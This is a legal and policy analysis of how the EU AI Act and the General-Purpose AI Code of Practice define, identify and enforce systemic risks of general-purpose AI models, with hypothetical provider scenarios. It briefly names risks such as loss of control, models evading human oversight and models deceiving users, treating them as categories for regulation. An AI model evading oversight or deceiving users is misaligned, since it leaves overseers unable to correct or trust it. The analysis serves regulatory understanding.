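Appendix 1.1 lists five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues took these from the negative effects in Article 3(65) of the Act. The types are broad and overlap, so the appendix adds examples, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

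Appendix 1.2 of the Code lists three "essential" characteristics of systemic risks, drawn from Article 3(65) of the Act: they are specific to high-impact capabilities, they have a significant impact on the Union market, and they can spread across the value chain. The Act leaves open what must be able to spread, but the Code specifies that it is the market impact.

The Code also lists six "contributing" characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, but does not specify how many a risk needs or how much each one counts. The names suggest that a risk without an essential characteristic is not systemic, and that the contributing ones help in doubtful cases. One contributing characteristic is that the risk "increases with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier". If any such increase made a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, this characteristic would add almost nothing to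 the essential characteristic of specificity. Specificity therefore probably requires more than a slight increase.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk in three groups: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other contextual factors. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding security flaws. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as stating falsehoods or favouring one group of people over another. An affordance is something its situation makes possible, such as access to a company's payment system. The contextual factors also include the numbers of business users and end-users, which overlap with the criteria for designation. A source is not in itself a risk, a point that the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, makes about capabilities, many of which also have beneficial uses.

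Appendix 1.4 contains the four specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which arise when a model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
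- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Except for loss of control, the definitions refer to a significant change the model causes, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. This fits the reading of Article 3(65) that a familiar danger can be systemic if frontier models make it much worse.

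### Two tracks

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways. One is to treat the four specified risks as systemic for every model the Code covers.

The open track covers all other risks and has three steps. The signatory first lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, drawing on the five types and their examples. It then analyses each risk's nature and sources, and finally decides which risks are systemic. The rest of the assessment covers those risks and the four specified ones.

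When compiling its list, the signatory must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and any initiative that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the panel's work on socio-technical risks produced a warning about bias in hiring, for example, signatories would have to consider it, but they would not have to agree that the risk was systemic.

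A signatory can still exclude a serious and well-documented harm at the last step, as non-consensual intimate images show. Hacker and colleagues describe how xAI's Grok produced them at scale on the social network X. The Code names such images as an example, so a signatory whose model generates pictures should put them on its list. But Hacker and colleagues note that image models far from the frontier also produce them, which makes the risk hard to describe as specific to high-impact capabilities. A signatory could argue that the newest models make the images much more realistic or easier to obtain. If it found no such difference, it could leave the risk out of the rest of its assessment under the Code.

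### Large-scale discrimination on the open track

Suppose six software companies build recruitment tools on the 400-billion-parameter model, and thousands of European employers use them to rank applicants. Tests show that the model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names, even when their CVs are otherwise identical. Discrimination is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, so it goes on the list. The provider then has to compare it with the nine characteristics:

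| Characteristic | In the recruitment example | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| *Essential* | | |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Weaker models are biased too, and research on whether better ones are worse is mixed | Uncertain |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Employers turn away qualified people in many countries | Probably |
| Impact can spread across the value chain | All six tools inherit the model's bias | Yes |
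| *Contributing* | | |
| Increases with capabilities or emerges at the frontier | The same mixed research applies | Uncertain |
| Increases with reach | More employers means more unfair rejections | Yes |
| Can happen rapidly | One update can alter every tool overnight, but the harm builds up over months | Partly |
| Can set off other risks or chain reactions | Someone who cannot find work may then be refused credit | Possibly |
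| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The provider can correct the model but not past hiring decisions | Partly |
| A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | One company's training choices affect applicants across the Union | Yes |

The market impact could be disputed if "market" referred only to commerce. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broader meaning that includes the fundamental rights on which the EU has built its market. The provider in this example hardly needs that argument, because bias in hiring has an obvious economic effect in stopping employers from choosing the best candidates.

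The result therefore depends on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. In the research Hacker and colleagues review, some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and OpenAI GPT families. Most of this evidence comes from comparing models by size, which is only a rough guide to capability. Hacker and colleagues nonetheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because people trust the most advanced models more and use them for more purposes.

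That conclusion depends on how the provider measures risk. Suppose an older model wrongly rejects 5% of applicants with foreign-sounding names, and the new one 6%. The risk to each applicant is nearly the same. But if employers use the new model to screen ten times as many of these applicants, it wrongly rejects twelve times as many people. Article 3(2) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't specify whether to measure them per decision or across the Union.

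If the total harm counts, a risk could qualify as specific to high-impact capabilities just because the model is widely used, even though Article 3(65) treats reach separately, as a cause of market impact. A cheap, mediocre model could be the most widely used. The argument is stronger if the model's capabilities explain why employers use it. An employer might let a frontier model interview candidates and choose between them, a task the employer would never have given to an older model. The resulting discrimination would then be partly due to the new capabilities. The connection to those capabilities is weak if the tools only search CVs for keywords, which ordinary software can do.

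The Code's recital on the precautionary principle supports including discrimination as a systemic risk. Signatories agree to consider where current trends in adoption and research are leading when scientific data are too limited for a complete assessment. This could justify treating discrimination as systemic before the evidence is conclusive, but a recital cannot waive an essential characteristic of systemic risk. Two careful providers could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

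Other candidates for systemic risk have different weaknesses. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, tend to become less frequent as models improve. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both of which are now old. They see only a narrow argument for calling this risk systemic, that advanced models make their errors more convincing. They are more confident that environmental damage qualifies, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy. But emissions come from the computation rather than from what the model can do, and they do not obviously spread from a model to the products built on it.

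### How the list changed

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that November, lists six compulsory risks. Besides early versions of the current four, they include large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. Independent experts wrote the draft before settling on a method for selecting risks, and they asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

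The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The second draft cut the list to five by making automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight". It kept discrimination but limited the category to models' own tendencies, excluding intentional misuse. The drafters also explained that, besides the legal definition and the nature of the risk, they considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether providers could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so.

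In a note in the same draft, the AI Office warned that the list might belong in its guidelines instead, because systemic risk must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code, so only signatories have committed to treating these four risks as systemic. Other providers must still assess possible systemic risks under Article 55.

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, cut the compulsory list to the present four risks. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that discrimination moved to an optional list, which also included risks to the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. The preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that gaps in the Code would not release providers from their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.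 The recitals of the final chapter omit that sentence, but Article 55 has the same effect.

The final Code of July 2025 kept the four compulsory risks and dropped the optional list. Many of the risks on that list, including discrimination, became examples that signatories "will draw upon" in the open track. Signatories must therefore once again consider discrimination when they begin identifying risks, but they do not have to conclude that it is a systemic risk.

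### The dispute over fundamental rights

Hacker and colleagues object that the Code leaves fundamental rights out of the specified risks, even though it names them as a type of risk and refers to them among the dangerous capabilities. The main exception is harmful manipulation, whose definition mentions fundamental rights and exploitation based on protected characteristics. They acknowledge that the open track can still cover these rights, but consider it too indirect because it leaves unclear whether providers and the AI Office will consider discrimination in practice.

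The third draft had drawn similar criticism. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, objected to making the assessment of fundamental rights, child abuse material and intimate images voluntary. CAIDP, an AI policy organisation that took part in the drafting, also objected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes the most detailed case. It argues that the drafters added an unnecessary second test: once a model qualified as having systemic risk, the particular risk also had to be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

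This criticism should be directed at the Act rather than the code, because the second hurdle comes from the definition in Article 3(65), which a voluntary code cannot change. The Center for Democracy and Technology makes a stronger argument that discrimination can pass the test. It cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did, yet were more prejudiced against its speakers. It also notes that the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A provider may therefore have to report a kind of harm that it never analysed as a systemic risk.

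The open track is the best answer to these critics. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, from AI Frontiers, counts risk identification among the Code's advances on existing practice because companies must consider several sources of risk, including a model's propensities. Discriminatory bias is one of those propensities, so a signatory that follows the appendix will find discrimination listed as both an example of a risk and a source of risk. If it still concludes that the risk is not systemic, the AI Office can ask to see the key decisions behind that conclusion. But this protection depends on the AI Office asking, whereas a signatory that ignores a specified risk plainly breaks its commitment.

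International practice may explain why the four risks are on the list in Appendix 1.4, but not why discrimination is no longer there. Article 56(1) requires codes to take account of international approaches, and the appendix gives this as one basis for its list. But the second draft also used recognition in international frameworks as a criterion, and it included discrimination. Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination in connection with international approaches.

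The third draft, as quoted by the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave a different reason, which was that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". This reason has some merit. Recruitment software is a high-risk AI system under the Act, so the six companies in the example must manage its risks. The Digital Omnibus has since banned some systems that produce intimate images or child abuse material, which supports addressing such harms directly.

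But the other laws leave gaps. A company that builds a recruitment tool can test it for bias but usually cannot retrain the underlying model. Many chat assistants are not high-risk systems. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess risks to fundamental rights. The argument has also weakened since March 2025, because the Digital Omnibus postponed much of the high-risk regime it relied on.

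Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, commenting on the third draft, argued that the selected risks would shut smaller companies and researchers out of developing the technology. Adding discrimination to the compulsory list would increase the work for every signatory, including those whose models nobody uses to make decisions about people. A narrower rule could avoid this by requiring a provider to assess the risk of discrimination only when it knows, or should expect, that customers will use its model in hiring, lending or similar decisions.

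### What signatories assess in practice

The public frameworks of three signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, concentrate on the specified risks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These are the Code's four specified risks, with sabotage added. The company says the framework is how it complies with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and "other regulatory requirements".

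The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists Google DeepMind's risk categories as misuse, machine-learning research and development, and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment. Misuse covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other two add little to the Code's list, because its definition of loss of control already includes misalignment and models that create or improve other models by themselves.

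OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not include harmful manipulation, while Google DeepMind's framework does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and reserves long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks for further research. The omission does not show a breach of the Code, because the version the report describes dates from April 2025, three months before the Code appeared. Google DeepMind's version is from September.

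None of these categories covers discrimination, privacy or the environment. OpenAI chooses its categories using its own research and feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government, and it takes legal mandates into account. This does not explain why a harm such as discrimination falls outside its framework. Anthropic's reference to regulatory requirements suggests a simpler explanation for its own list, that companies write their frameworks around the risks the rules name.

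That would support Hacker and colleagues' concern, but the public evidence is incomplete. A framework describes a company's general approach, while the open track applies to each model. A signatory may have considered discrimination and rejected it as a systemic risk, or assessed it fully, in documents that only the AI Office sees.

In February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories to encourage consistent use of the Code, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The AI Office could use this taskforce to clarify what it expects. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, it discussed how information about models' real-world use could support systemic risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information would be particularly useful for assessing discrimination, which may become visible only after thousands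 of decisions. CADE's account mentions no discussion of risks beyond the four specified ones.

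## Where the classification criteria and the Code's taxonomy match and where they part

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it considers the model's autonomy, tools and users, among other criteria. Signatories of the Code consider many of the same facts when they look for systemic risks. The table compares the criteria in Article 51 and Annex XIII with the nearest items in Appendix 1 of the Code.

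| Criterion for the status | Nearest item in Appendix 1 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, parameters and training data | None | No counterpart. The appendix mentions computational power, but only as something a model has access to |
| Benchmarks and other capability tests | None | No counterpart. The Code uses tests later, to analyse risks |
| Ability to learn new tasks | Ability to learn new tasks | Close |
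| Autonomy | Ability to operate autonomously; level of human oversight | Close |
| Tool access | Ability to use tools; access to tools | Close, but the Code separates skill from access |
| Scalability | Scalability | Close |
| Types of input and output | Ability to process several types | Close |
| Business users | Number of business users | Close, but without the figure of 10,000 |
| Registered end-users | Number of end-users, including users of products built on the model | Wider in the Code |
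| None | Propensities, such as discriminatory bias | Only in the Code |
| None | Specific dangerous abilities, such as evading human oversight | Only in the Code |
| None | Circumstances such as the release strategy and how easily users can remove safeguards | Only in the Code |

The classification criteria in Annex XIII and the Code's taxonomy overlap most on general abilities and number of users. Training compute counts only toward classification, probably because it does not describe how harm could occur. Propensities matter only in the Code, so if two models have the same test scores and number of users but one deceives its users far more often, no criterion in Annex XIII clearly separates them.

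The release strategy could still affect classification. According to recital 111, on Mishcon de Reya's page, thresholds and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities "could take into account the way the model will be placed on the market". For example, the Commission could use this to justify a lower compute threshold for models that anyone can download.

An item that appears in both the Act's criteria and the Code can also serve a different purpose in each. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model has 12,000 business users. Under the Act's designation criteria, that is enough to presume a high market impact. The Code has no such cut-off, so the provider must consider how the number of users affects each risk. It matters little for the risk of one skilled group planning a single attack, but a great deal for the risk of the model ranking job applicants unfairly.

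Neither list counts everyone a model affects. The Joint Research Centre study of reach by Röttger and colleagues counts only people who interact directly with a model, and the Code's wider count still covers only users. In the recruitment example, both would count the recruiters but not the applicants. Under the Code, the provider would consider the applicants when estimating the severity of the harm.

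For classification, Hobbhahn and colleagues favour benchmarks of general capabilities over benchmarks of "specific failure modes or propensities". Their full set adds two tests in which models work as agents, with tools for running commands and editing code. One covers software problems and the other machine-learning engineering. These tests are relevant to autonomy and tool use, but a high score would not show whether a model tries to evade oversight.

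Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) similarly say that benchmarks in general were not designed to measure systemic risks. To find the gaps, they used a language model to match 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and propensities in the Code. A provider therefore cannot assume that the scores it sent the Commission about a model's status will also work for its risk assessment.

### High-impact capabilities as a double test

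The Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. On the Code's open track, the provider then applies the same concept to each risk, because Appendix 1.2.1 requires every systemic risk to be "specific to high-impact capabilities".

The first test compares the model with other models, while the second concerns the source of a particular risk. Even the best model has some risks unrelated to its lead over the others.

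The effect of the second test depends on which of Hacker and colleagues' three readings of "specific to" applies. Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model is considering two privacy risks. The model sometimes reveals personal details that it memorised in training, and it can also work out who wrote an anonymous post. The provider estimates how many people each risk would harm in a year, and how many a weaker model would harm if it were used equally widely:

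| Risk | Weaker model | New model | Category reading | Level reading | Shared-capability reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing memorised details | 100,000 | 102,000 | Out | Out | In |
| Identifying anonymous authors | 500 | 8,000 | Out | In | In |

If the category of risk must be specific to frontier models, neither privacy risk counts as systemic, because weaker models also threaten privacy. If it is enough that frontier models have the relevant capability, both count. On the level reading, which Hacker and colleagues accept, the risk must be significantly higher at the frontier, so only the risk to anonymous authors counts. The provider may ignore the other risk, which harms more than twelve times as many people. Data protection law would still apply to both.

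Hacker and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting the shared-capability reading. The first is that the Code lists fairly specific capabilities, such as those for cyberattacks. This is weak because the same list includes processing text and images, which much weaker models can do. The Code is also subordinate to Article 3(65), so it cannot settle what the article means. The second reason is that the Guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models, but this shows only the Commission's view. The third reason is better, because Article 51 identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and large amounts of compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough.

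The level reading is also hard to apply, because neither the Code nor the Guidelines specifies which weaker model to use for the comparison. A provider might find little difference for any risk if it chose a model released last month, but a large difference for most risks if it chose a three-year-old model. The result also changes as weaker models improve. If a cheap model became equally good at identifying anonymous authors, this risk could drop out of the assessment just as it became more widespread.

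For signatories, the four specified risks are exempt from this test. A signatory must assess harmful manipulation even if much weaker models are equally persuasive. In that case, a provider that has not signed the Code could argue that manipulation is not a systemic risk under Article 3(65) and that Article 55 does not require the provider to assess it. The Code may therefore require more than the Act on this point.

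### Classification comes first

A provider cannot use the Code's taxonomy to determine whether a model has systemic risk under the Act. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "model" as "a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", so a provider applies Appendix 1 only to a model that is already classified that way. A model could have every propensity listed there without being classified as having systemic risk.

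The European Commission did not connect the classification criteria to the Code's taxonomy either. It published the Guidelines eight days after the Code, but their section on classification does not mention the four specified risks. That section relies on compute, capabilities and the criteria in Annex XIII.

Information from an assessment can still help the Commission find models to designate. Signatories must consider what they know about "similar models", which, under the glossary, may or may not have systemic-risk status. While assessing its large model, a provider might learn that an unclassified 70-billion-parameter model is almost as good at finding security flaws. If the provider included this in its report to the AI Office, the Commission could consider designating the smaller model, but it would have to base its decision on Annex XIII.

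#### Could the four risks support an exemption?

A provider might find that its model gives no material help with weapons or cyberattacks, cannot manipulate people on a large scale and poses no material risk of loss of control. This finding could support an argument under Article 52(2) that the model presents no systemic risks, but the provider would also have to rule out systemic risks outside the Code's list of four, because the Act's definition covers those too.

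The finding must also hold without mitigations, because the Commission does not accept them as grounds for an exemption. Signatories have to produce some of the necessary evidence anyway. Their reports to the AI Office compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. Only the results from the full-ability tests would help under Article 52(2).

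However, this evidence will usually come too late. A provider presents its arguments with its notification, typically before training, but the full assessment under the Code is due before release. When it submits the notification, the provider may have only forecasts and results from earlier models.

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory identifies the four specified risks as "systemic risks stemming from the model", whatever its tests show. The Commission could cite this as an admission that the model presents systemic risks. The signatory could fairly reply that it had only followed a procedure that applies to every model with systemic-risk status. Its reply would be stronger if its documents stated clearly that it listed the four risks because of that procedure.

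### Proposals to connect status and risk

On 14 October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced a collection of six external studies on general-purpose models, including those by Hobbhahn and Röttger and their colleagues. The studies do not represent the Commission's position. Two of the six examine how the criteria for systemic-risk status could relate to the risks in the third draft of the Code.

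Röttger and colleagues ask whether the duties that follow from systemic-risk status would reduce the risks from a model's reach. They find that red-teaming (testing by simulated attackers) and protecting the model's parameters mainly address frontier capabilities, but that most of the other duties are general enough to cover reach as well. For example, a provider's report could include tests for political bias. The Code's methods could therefore deal with such risks, but a provider would not necessarily have to use them, because it could first exclude bias from the assessment on the grounds that weaker models are equally biased.

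In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes using evidence of specific harms in classification itself. Every general-purpose model would first take fairly cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored below a minimum level and raised no warning signs would generally need no further safety tests. All other models, and any model intended for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis, would then take more demanding tests of particular risks, such as cyber offence.

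This would make propensities part of classification and help the Commission find models that are dangerous despite mediocre general scores. It also fits recital 111, under which thresholds should predict systemic risk as well as capabilities.

Vanschoren does not make clear whether a model would need both frontier capabilities and harmful propensities to be classified as having systemic risk, or only one. Requiring both would conflict with Article 51(1)(a), under which high-impact capabilities are sufficient. It could also let a provider avoid the classification by running the safety tests with the model's safeguards switched on.

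Using safety tests as an additional route to systemic-risk status would be easier to reconcile with the Act. The Commission could add propensities to Annex XIII by delegated act and consider them when designating models. But it would still have to find that a model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models, and a harmful tendency is not clearly a capability or an impact. The Centre does not appear to have published a later study that resolves these problems.

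### An ageing frontier model

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model was among the best when it was released, but two years later a dozen models are far better at almost everything. The old model is still on sale, thousands of companies use it, and it can still solve 44% of the specialist hacking exercises when someone removes its safeguards.

The old model no longer has high-impact capabilities under the moving standard in paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, but the compute presumption still applies to it.

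#### Does the status lapse?

A provider can argue from the wording of Article 51(1)(a) that its model's systemic-risk status has lapsed. A model has that status if it "has" high-impact capabilities, and the present tense suggests that it must continue to have them. Hacker and colleagues read the Act the same way.

A model probably keeps its systemic-risk status while the presumption applies, even if more advanced models overtake it. The Guidelines support this reading because they compare models at the time of notification. If the status lapsed automatically, each provider would have to decide for itself when its model had fallen far enough behind, and could stop complying with Article 55 without telling anyone. The Act requires a provider to present evidence to the Commission if it wants to rebut the presumption at the outset, and it would be strange to require less for a later rebuttal.

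If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the presumption would no longer apply to the old model. Its status began without a Commission decision, so it could probably end without one too. This would be less clear if the Commission had rejected the provider's argument under Article 52(2), because that decision would have confirmed the model's status. The provider would be wise to ask the Commission to withdraw the decision before changing anything.

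The Commission could then designate the old model if it thought the risks were still serious. But Annex XIII would require it to compare the model with the most advanced models at that time, so the model's hacking ability would count for less than it did two years earlier, even though it had not changed. The Commission might therefore have to base the designation on the model's large number of users.

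#### How the Code treats the same model

The old model remains in tier 2 for cyber offence because it can still solve the same exercises, but its risk may change. Criminals might find a new way around its safeguards, or hospitals might use newer models to fix the flaws the old one can find. The provider must consider such changes for as long as the model is on the market.

The Code reduces some of the work as a model ages. Providers update their reports every six months only for their most capable models, so they can stop the regular updates for an old model once they have released several better ones.

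Reducing the provider's routine work on an ageing model is more sensible than ending the model's systemic-risk status, because the provider must still respond if the danger increases. If the status lapsed, Article 55 would no longer require any response, even if thousands of companies still used the model.

Hacker and colleagues also point out that progress might slow down. If the best models stopped improving, others would catch up, and it would be unclear which were the "most advanced". A provider could still use its tiers, because they do not require it to rank its model against others. The EU's Digital Services Act also avoids the problem by basing an online platform's status on its own number of users.

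### One model, many versions

The Guidelines and the Code also differ in what they count as one model. The Guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. Under the Code, a model can have many versions, which may differ in their training, tools or safeguards, and the provider must sometimes consider them separately.

Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model has three versions. The first is a public chat assistant that refuses dangerous requests. The second has no such safeguards, and only the provider's own testers use it. The third has extra security tools and is available only to vetted customers.

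These versions are classified as one model with one status. The provider does not need to notify the Commission of each version, and it could not obtain an exemption under Article 52(2) for the chat assistant alone. Any systemic risks that the testers' version presents count as risks of the model.

For the risk assessment, the provider must consider all the versions that together account for the model's systemic risk. According to Samwald and colleagues, these include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards and those that people use widely. All three versions in the example matter because someone could steal the testers' version, vetted customers could misuse the security tools, and a small flaw in the chat assistant could affect millions of people. The provider's report must describe the versions the provider uses or puts on the market and explain how their risks and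 safeguards differ.

When the Code compares models, however, "model" means a single version. This affects the relief the Code gives to similarly safe or safer models. A chat assistant might be no more dangerous than last year's and so need no external evaluation for cyber offence, while a version with security tools still needs one. The same rule applies to the exemption from the Code's security measures, so a simplified version might be exempt while the full one is not.

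#### A distilled model

The provider might distil its 400-billion-parameter model into a 70-billion-parameter one that is cheaper to run. In paragraph 23 of the Guidelines, the Commission gives distillation as an example of a technique that makes it hard to tell whether the result is a new model or another version of the original. Its broad approach suggests that the smaller model is part of the larger one's lifecycle and shares its status.

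But the Guidelines also exclude the parent model's training compute from a distilled model's total. That rule would have little purpose if the two were always the same model, so the distilled model is probably separate, at least when the provider trains a new set of parameters.

Whether the smaller model counts as a version of the larger one could decide whether Article 55 applies to the model most people use. If it counts as a version and 20,000 businesses adopt it, the provider must include it in the assessment because of its wide use. If it is a separate model below the compute threshold, without high-impact capabilities of its own, Article 55 applies to it only if the Commission designates it.

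## Enforcing the status and enforcing the assessment

Suppose two companies each train a model like the 400-billion-parameter one in the earlier examples, using 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Company A never notifies the Commission, although its engineers test the model thoroughly and fix the dangers they find. Company B notifies the Commission on time, but it tests for cyber offence only with the model's safeguards on, reports that the risk is negligible and releases the model.

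Company A has breached Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act and Company B has breached Article 55, but Company A's model may well be safer than Company B's.

The Commission can prove Company A's breach from records of how many chips it used, for how long, and when its managers approved the training run. It does not need to show that the model is dangerous. Company A must also comply with Article 55, whether or not it has notified the Commission, but the Commission would have to prove any breach of that article separately.

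To prove Company B's breach, the Commission must judge the quality of the company's testing. It would ask whether the testers used the model version with the fewest safeguards, whether their scenarios were realistic and whether competent evaluators would have found more. It may have to repeat some of the tests itself.

### The two alerts in Article 90

Under Article 90(1), the scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a)) or meets the Article 51 conditions for classification (point (b)). The panel's remit includes both systemic risks and model classification, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

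Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert under Article 90(1)(a), which is the risk alert rather than the classification alert. Evidence of a particular danger can therefore start the procedure for giving a model a legal status. The Commission must then decide using the criteria in Annex XIII, which do not measure harm.

For example, the panel might find that the customer-service model with 20,000 business users steers people towards one political party. The panel could send a risk alert, but the Commission would have to justify designation by the model's capabilities or number of users, because political bias is not among the criteria.

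There is a sensible explanation for this, though it could also be a drafting mistake. A model meets the second condition in Article 51 only once the Commission has made a decision about it, so the panel can hardly suspect that a model already meets it. The classification alert must therefore be mainly for models like Company A's, which have high-impact capabilities that nobody has notified. The Commission can designate those models under Article 52(1), which does not mention alerts. The risk alert would then be for models that lack the status but may deserve it because their impact is equivalent.

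The rest of the drafting is less clear. Article 51(1)(b) mentions a qualified alert without specifying which kind. Article 90(3) requires every alert to give a contact point for the provider of the "model with systemic risk", even when the panel is asking whether the model has that status. Article 90(1)(a) omits the word "systemic", so on a literal reading the panel could send an alert about a harm that much weaker models also cause. The article's heading refers to systemic risks, however, which suggests a narrower reading.

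If the panel issued the wrong kind of alert, it would probably do little harm. After either kind, the Commission may use its investigative powers once it has informed the AI Board, and it may designate a model on its own initiative using whatever the panel has told it.

### What each power depends on

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 set out the Commission's main enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models. Some of these powers depend on a model's status, some depend on evidence of a risk, and several depend on neither.

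| Power | Does the model need systemic-risk status? | Must there be evidence of a risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | No | No |
| Evaluate a model to check compliance (Article 92(1)(a)) | No | No |
| Evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (Article 92(1)(b)) | Yes | No, although a risk alert is a typical reason |
| Request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93(1)(a)) | No | No |
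| Request mitigation (Article 93(1)(b)) | Not expressly | Yes |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93(1)(c)) | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Make a provider's mitigation commitments binding (Article 93(3)) | Yes | There must be a systemic risk to address |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | Only if the duty breached depends on it | No |

#### Requests for information and evaluations

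Under Article 91, the Commission may ask any provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It can therefore ask Company A about training compute before it knows whether Company A's model has systemic-risk status. It would want Company B's test reports and the reasoning behind them.

If the provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model to check compliance. The Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks, without first showing that the answers were insufficient. It must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation.

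An evaluation would add little to the case against Company A unless the company denied that its model had high-impact capabilities, but it could decide the case against Company B. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. If the experts removed the safeguards and the model then solved 44% of the specialist hacking exercises, as in the earlier example, the result would be strong evidence against Company B's claim that the risk was negligible.

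#### Corrective measures

Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. It does not mention Article 52 or Article 55, so it gives the Commission no express power to order Company A to notify its model or Company B to repeat its assessment. The omission hardly matters for Company A, because the Commission can designate the model without a notification.

The omission matters more for Company B. The Commission may request mitigation only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A poor assessment does not meet that test. If the Commission's experts found the model harmless, Company B would still have breached Article 55, but the Commission would have no grounds to request mitigation. It could fine the company, and the threat of further fines might persuade the company to assess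 the model properly.

Conversely, a provider might meet all its duties and still release a model with a danger that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If an evaluation revealed the danger, the Commission could request mitigation without proving a breach.

Article 93(1)(b) does not expressly limit mitigation requests to models with systemic-risk status. The AI Office could in theory discover a systemic risk while checking whether an unclassified model complied with Article 53. But the provider could rely on paragraph 34 of the Guidelines to deny that an unclassified model presents any systemic risk. The Commission would probably designate the model before requesting mitigation.

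The only condition on restriction, withdrawal and recall is the general requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this means the Commission could withdraw Company A's model because of the missing notification, but that would be hard to defend as proportionate when designation and a fine would deal with the breach. The case for withdrawal would be much stronger if Company B's model were dangerous and the company refused to improve its safeguards.

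Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Company B could use this procedure to avoid a longer dispute about its safeguards. It would not help Company A with its failure to notify, because mitigating a risk does not remedy that failure.

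#### Fines

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies when turnover is below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to 7.5% of its turnover.

The same maximum fine applies to both companies, and the Commission must show that each acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Duration is easy to calculate for Company A, because it starts when the notification deadline passes. For Company B, gravity would probably matter more, including how dangerous the model was and how obvious the flaws in the tests were.

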